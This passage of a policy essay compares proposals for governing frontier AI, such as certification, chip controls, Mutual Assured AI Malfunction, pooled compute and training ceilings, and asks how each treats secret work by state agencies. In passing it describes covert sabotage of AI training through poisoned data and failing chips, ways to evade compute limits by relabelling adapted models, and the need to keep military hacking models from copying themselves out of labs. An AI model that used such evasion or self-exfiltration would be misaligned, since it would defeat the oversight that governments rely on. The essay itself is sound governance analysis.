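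Extending certification to armed forces later would be difficult. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that many defence rules are unpublished. An auditor would therefore have to ask each ministry for its rules before judging whether they were good enough.

### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge would back certification with control over chips. His paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* begins with national rules. Companies would notify their government before a frontier training run, then submit a risk assessment. Eventually they might also need prior approval, as they would for some dangerous biological experiments and rocket launches. Auditors could send coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. A late response might mean that the chip was busy with an undeclared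 run, but the auditor would learn nothing else about the chip's work.

An International AI Agency would monitor these national systems, and a Secure Chips Agreement would deny the best chips to any country whose system the agency had not certified. Belfield thinks this could work because the supply of chips is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear goods. Each nuclear good under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Finally, the United States and its allies would move their largest training runs into a joint project with private companies, and later seek agreements with adversaries.

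This plan leaves state agencies free mostly because its domestic rules apply to companies. Belfield wants governments to be sure that nobody conducts a frontier training run without their knowledge. An intelligence agency could keep a run secret from the public and still fully meet that aim, because its own government would know about it. A foreign government would be reassured only if the International AI Agency's audits included military data centres.

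The threat to withhold chips works best on countries with no other supplier. It is weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and it will weaken against China if Chinese factories catch up. Belfield adds that his plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

### Threatening sabotage instead of signing a treaty

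*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on the threat of sabotage rather than on certificates. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence, because its own survival would be in danger whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. Since every government can expect this, none should try to build one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

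Sabotage could begin covertly, with spies finding out what a rival was building and insiders or hackers then corrupting its training data or making its chips fail more often. Training results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so the victim might never learn why its model had turned out badly. If that did not work, the attacker could openly disable the data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at it, and as a last resort threaten targets unrelated to AI.

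To keep such a standoff from turning into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain these steps to each other in advance and build large data centres far from cities. States would also agree not to put data centres in bunkers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. A data centre in a bunker would in any case take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

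Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities it would forbid, and they reject a single national project because China would attack or sabotage it. Under their proposal, companies would face only light regulation at home, such as mandatory testing and clearer liability, and armed forces would be encouraged to adopt AI. An intelligence agency would therefore have almost complete freedom under its own country's law, and the main limit on its research would be what foreign governments would tolerate.

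Inspections can still be useful. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to show that its data centre is harmless, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was building a forbidden model. They describe this as speculative. It might suit a classified site because the program, unlike a human inspector's memory, could be erased afterwards. But each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the program.

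They do not expect the standoff to last forever. Once trust had grown, they would allow a "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors while several governments supervise.

The proposal drew criticism almost immediately. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone would notice. Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack because of what a rival's computers may soon be able to do, which is closer to preventive war. David Abecassis of MIRI argued that deterrence needs a line that both sides can see being crossed, and that a sudden acceleration of AI research would be a poor one because it might leave no time to respond. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold warned that spies could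 miss a breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for one and provoke a needless attack.

Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied that deterrence remains the best option. They argued that deterrence has never required certainty, since a government may hold back if there is a fair chance that a rival will find out and act.

The reply is stronger for companies than for state laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that a single unknown flaw in Slack, the office messaging service, or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects. An intelligence agency's researchers work on isolated networks and leave their phones outside. If a government moved its most advanced work from a company into such an agency, the work would become harder to watch and to sabotage, and a rival would have to decide whether to attack with much worse information. MAIM therefore works best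 when the dangerous research stays in places that are fairly easy to spy on, and a legal exemption gives governments a reason to move it elsewhere.

### A shared owner for the chips

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy keeps the threat of sabotage but adds an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few remote, guarded sites. AI research above a compute threshold could happen only at those sites, and the threshold would fall as algorithms improved. The organisation would start with a strong executive like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four neighbours pooled the industries they would have needed to fight each other again.

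Governments would also keep the means to stop the organisation if someone captured it. Perhaps 30 per cent of the members could together switch off the chips remotely, and in an extreme case a single state could bomb a site. A minority of members could also impose a pause.

This plan leaves the security agencies very little. They could use the organisation's models only for approved purposes, on tracked computers, and the organisation would monitor every model's inputs and outputs. An analyst who used a model to translate an intercepted call would have to let foreign officials see the call. States would slowly regain some computing power as trust grew, but only for approved and monitored uses.

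The low threshold for switching off chips prevents a large group of members from protecting a dangerous project. But in an organisation of 20 members with equal votes, any six could disable a system that the other 14 relied on, perhaps in the middle of a war. Willing states would also try to coerce reluctant ones into joining, by announcing in advance the point at which they would intervene against others' AI projects. A government threatened this way might build a hidden data centre instead of joining.

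### One ceiling, with secrecy below it

An agency that asks for an exemption may want permission to do something others may not do, or it may only want to keep its work secret. Laws often grant both together, but they can be separated. For example, the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations keeps the contents of a diplomatic bag secret by barring customs officers from opening it, but the embassy may use the bag only for diplomatic documents and articles for official use. Officers can still see how big the bag is, and in 1984 the Swiss authorities refused to accept a nine-tonne Soviet lorry as a diplomatic bag.

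A ceiling on training could work in the same way. Nobody, including armies, could train a model with more than a set amount of compute. Below that amount, state agencies could train, adapt and use models without telling anyone what the models were for. Scher and colleagues' treaty comes close to this for existing models, which armies could keep using, but it would require foreign approval for new training well below its ceiling. A system with only a ceiling would drop that requirement.

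Inspectors could check compliance with the ceiling by counting the chips at declared sites. An agency with 1,000 H100s would need more than nine months to train one model to a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a rival that trusts the count need not worry much about what the agency does in the meantime.

An agency might evade the computing limit by training a model up to it, calling the model finished, and then "adapting" it with as much computing again. The limit should therefore apply to the total computing used for a model and for every earlier model from which it was built. It should also cover the computing used to produce artificial training data, since one model can generate millions of examples for the next. Outsiders could not check this total at a secret site, but could only work out the largest total that the site's chips could have reached.

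Many agencies will want far more than 1,000 chips, because running a model for tens of thousands of analysts takes a lot of computing. Those chips could also train a forbidden model, so each additional chip gives rivals more reason to worry, unless devices still in development can verify that the chips are only running finished models.

A small amount of further training can also make a model much more dangerous. An agency with a secret collection of software flaws could teach an existing model to exploit them using a tiny fraction of the original compute. A ceiling would not prevent this, because it limits how powerful general models become but leaves governments free to turn the permitted ones into weapons. Intelligence agencies might accept the ceiling for that reason, but people who mainly fear AI-assisted cyberattacks would gain little from it.

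### Secret work under supervision

A supervised exemption lets an agency do what others may not, but replaces the ordinary rules with secret ones. The agency would need permission from a panel of security-cleared inspectors before starting a large training run, and would report the run in secret to a legislative committee. The model would have to pass the same safety tests as a commercial one, but the results would be classified. The permission would expire after perhaps a year unless the panel renewed it.

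Governments already use each of these methods. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses power stations but not the Energy Department's weapons plants, so in 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose staff have security clearances and inspect those plants. The board cannot order changes, but the energy secretary must respond to its recommendations. In Britain, a minister's warrant to intercept someone's calls normally needs a senior judge's approval before it takes effect.

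American law also requires the president to approve covert operations in writing and report them to the congressional intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight leading members, so the duty can easily be narrowed. Expiry dates are harder to avoid, because the agency loses its power unless lawmakers renew it. The provision that the NSA had once used to collect Americans' telephone records lapsed in March 2020 when Congress failed to renew it.

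Applying the same safety tests is complicated because an agency may want a model for the very ability that could make a commercial model fail, such as breaking into a power company's network. The panel would have to separate tests of what a model can do from tests of whether people can control it. A military hacking model could reasonably be excused from a limit on hacking ability. But the control tests matter more for such a model than for a chatbot, and its developers should still have to show that it attacks only the targets it is given, cannot copy itself out of the laboratory, and would be hard to steal.

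Some of the test methods could come from work on weapons. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that rules should depend on how a system behaves, not on labels such as "fully autonomous". A drone may switch between human and automatic control during one mission, and a program that only recommends targets can still affect who is killed. They would require extra oversight for systems that both rely on machine learning in a way that brings specific risks, such as performing worse in unfamiliar surroundings, and contribute, with some autonomy, to decisions or advice about lethal force.

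Simmons-Edler and colleagues want civilian AI researchers to help write the standards, since armed forces often lack the expertise. Their examples suggest what a panel should test. A targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and a system tested only in temperate Europe may perform badly in the tropics. A model may also drift after deployment without its operators noticing.

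But their definition would miss much of the research at issue. A model that breaks into foreign computers to read files does not advise on lethal force, and neither does a large general model that an agency trains before deciding how to use it. A legislature that adopted the definition would need to add a condition about training compute or cyber operations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also worry that classified funding stops university researchers from publishing and working with foreign colleagues. Supervision by a secret panel would not prevent this, and a generous exemption could make it worse by drawing more researchers into classified projects.

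The main weakness is that the supervisors and the agency belong to the same state. A determined president could appoint a friendly panel. Even an excellent panel would do little to reassure a foreign government, which could not read its reports or know whether it had ever refused a request. A state could invite foreign inspectors under managed access, but they could confirm the number of chips much more easily than the quality of the safety tests.

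### One training run under four designs

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that finds and exploits software flaws. With 50,000 H100s, the run would take about 58 days. Foreign satellites would probably reveal the site but not its purpose.

**Under civilian certification**, the agency needs permission only from its own government and need not tell the International AI Organization. If the agency rented a commercial data centre, the operator would notice a run of that size and would have to decide whether its duty to report frontier training covered a secret customer. A rival could verify that the country regulates its companies properly, but would learn nothing about the agency. Belfield's plan would probably have the same result unless governments extended its approvals and audits to themselves.

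**Under mutual sabotage**, the government doesn't need foreign approval for the training run, but it has to guess whether anyone will attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop more cyberattacks that can disable a rival's AI project, so this model could be part of the deterrent. They also list a cyberweapon able to destroy a country's critical infrastructure among the "superweapons" that could upset the balance between states. The same model might serve both purposes. A rival would learn of the model only through spies or an inspection the agency's government agreed to, and might have to decide whether to sabotage it without knowing which purpose it served. In the multi-sovereign version, the agency would have to ask the international organisation to train the model, and the organisation would presumably refuse to build an offensive weapon for one member.

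**Under a common ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP**, the run is illegal and nobody can approve it, but the agency could secretly adapt an existing model instead. If the agency had accepted a small chip allowance, a rival could verify that it had too few chips for the larger run. If the agency kept 50,000 chips to run permitted models, the rival would need evidence of how the agency used them. Under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, like the one in Forethought's draft treaty, the agency could do the run without telling anyone.

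**Under supervised exemption**, the panel must approve the run, and a few legislators learn of it. The public might see a yearly total of approved runs. A rival could verify almost nothing unless the state also admitted foreign inspectors.

| | Enforceability | Pace | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Civilian certification** | Good for companies that depend on trade, none for state laboratories | May slow careless companies, but not state projects | Many countries could take part, but armies escape the rules |
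| **Belfield's four institutions** | Better than certification alone while chips are scarce | Depends on how fast the allied project moves | Broader than one national project, but the US leads it |
| **Mutual sabotage** | Depends on good spies and a willingness to attack | Could delay superintelligence, with little effect on lesser systems | Strong states decide, and nobody else has a vote |
| **Multi-sovereign strategy** | Strong if nearly all advanced chips are in shared sites | Members can pause research together | Members can restrain the organisation, but others join under threat |
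| **Common ceiling** | Good for large runs, poor for small ones and for large sites that run permitted models | Slows growth in model size, but better algorithms weaken it | The same limit applies to everyone |
| **Supervised exemption** | Fair at home if the panel is independent, very weak abroad | Adds some delay to each project | Citizens get indirect oversight, foreigners none |

A state could also make its supervised exemption subject to a common ceiling. Its own panel would examine what the agency's models do, which foreigners could not be allowed to see, while foreign inspectors counted the chips. This would require less trust than either arrangement alone, because a corrupt panel could not approve a run larger than the chips allowed. In the example, the agency would still have to give up its 10²⁶ FLOP model, and its government would have to believe that every rival agency had done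 the same.
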